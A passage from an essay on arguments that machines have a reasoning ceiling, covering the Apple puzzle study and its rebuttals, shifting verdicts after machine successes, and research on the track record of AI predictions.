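- In the river crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.
- In the blocks puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

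Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with similar models that don't, usually giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, written reasoning helped. On hard ones, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving a model the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

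Alex Lawsen replied within days, making three main points in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as his co-author. First, the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions didn't fit into the models' output, and some outputs included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. Second, the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. Third, models did well with 15 discs when he asked for a program to print the moves rather than for the full list. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, so each point needs checking separately.

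We can check the first point with some arithmetic. A tower of $N$ discs takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the lists have these lengths:

| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them once | Chance of a perfect list at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

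The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. This limit explains the failures with 13 or more discs, but the models already failed most of the time with around eight to ten. The last column shows that a small, steady error rate could account for some of those failures, since one wrong move makes the whole list wrong.

The second point also explains only part of the results, because the models often failed crossings with three pairs, which do have a solution. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible crossings, the models easily solved very large ones, some with more than 100 pairs. Crossings of that size need a bigger boat and can be solved by repeating a simple pattern, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The models still struggled with about eight discs, even when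 they worked in stages. The original study had therefore found a real weakness, but the test itself had caused some of the failures.

But the weakness turned out not to be a ceiling. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They had several fresh copies of a small language model vote on each move. Because they supplied the method, their result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure, but it doesn't show that models can discover one.

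Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless wrote in October 2026 that machines' inability to cope with unfamiliar sequences was "already obvious" from the Apple study. Even if all its results had been sound, a study of a few models from early 2025 could not confirm a claim about every possible machine. The study also didn't compare the models with people. Someone who had to write out 1,023 moves without looking at the pegs would probably make mistakes too, and we wouldn't conclude from those mistakes that people can't reason.

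A failure is weak evidence for a ceiling if it disappears when researchers change something other than the ability being tested, such as the answer format. A failure that persists across better models, different formats and added tools is stronger evidence.

### When a success stops counting

Defenders of an argument can also avoid a refutation by changing what the argument predicts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people once regarded chess as a high point of human intellect but decided it wasn't a sufficient test after machines mastered it.

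The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought." He was right to change his mind, because Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

When IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, Searle wrote that Watson didn't know it had won. This was consistent with his earlier position, since the Chinese room argument had never implied that such programs would lose.

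A less defensible change of verdict appears in a story told by the composer David Cope, which Ryan Blitstein reported in *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* (2010). A chemistry professor heard a piece by Cope's composing program at a concert, without knowing what had written it, and called it one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later he heard the same piece at Cope's lecture about the program and said he could tell immediately that a computer had composed it, because it had no heart or soul. We have only Cope's recollection, and he had an interest in telling the story. But if it is accurate, the music was the same both times, so what the professor heard can't explain his new verdict.

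A defender of a ceiling argument can legitimately move from performance to "real" understanding, or replace one test with another, if they admit that the original prediction failed, give a reason that would have been just as good before the machine succeeded, and apply the change in both directions. The reason might be that the answers had leaked or that the test allowed a shortcut. Applying the change in both directions means accepting, for example, that if winning at chess isn't evidence of intelligence, a program's defeats at chess were never evidence that it lacked intelligence.

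A defender who withdraws the prediction about performance also has to withdraw the claim that there is a ceiling. Someone may reasonably say that a machine proves theorems without understanding them, but to predict from this that it will never prove harder ones, they would need a separate argument that proving harder theorems requires understanding.

### Famous predictions under examination

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions and arguments, from optimists as well as sceptics, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The five were the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, Dreyfus's early criticism, Searle's Chinese room, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to develop drives such as self-protection.

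The Dartmouth organisers were leading experts with reasons for their optimism, but they were badly wrong to expect ten people to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as language and forming concepts. Dreyfus had no background in programming, yet his criticism of the AI programs of the 1960s was largely right. Kurzweil's case shows why predictors shouldn't mark their own work. He gave his predictions high marks, but volunteers who rated them independently judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true, which is still respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead.

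Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that all predictions should express more uncertainty. They found expert judgement particularly unreliable about when human-level AI would arrive. So a famous author's confidence for or against a ceiling adds little support beyond the argument's premises.

Research on predictions can also contain mistakes. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts about AI looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this finding to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their published dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

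### A failed argument doesn't remove the ceiling

The failure of many ceiling arguments doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Leopold Aschenbrenner came close to concluding that there is none in *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that "you should never bet against deep learning" (training neural networks with many layers). He recalled LeCun's failed prediction about the object on a table and wrote that sceptics had repeatedly said what deep learning couldn't do and had quickly been proved wrong.

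That record is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction of the same kind, but not to believe that machines can do everything. Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Failed predictions on either side don't show whether a ceiling exists.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. In 1847 the mathematician Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a false assumption about factorising certain numbers. His proof failed, but the theorem was true, as Wiles showed in 1995.

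We can estimate how much the failed arguments should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some ceiling exists near human level, and that if it did, there would be a 30 per cent chance that somebody would have found a sound proof by now. Since nobody has found one, the chance of a ceiling falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8}\approx 0.15.$$

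If real ceilings are harder to prove than that, the chance falls even less. Both starting numbers are invented, but the failed proofs would bring the chance close to zero only if a real ceiling would almost certainly have been proved by now.

When a machine has reached some level at a task, that rules out a ceiling below that level for that task. It doesn't show how much further machines can go, or whether they will do equally well at other tasks. The claim that machines have no ceiling short of the laws of physics is also about machines nobody has built, so it needs its own premises and its own test.
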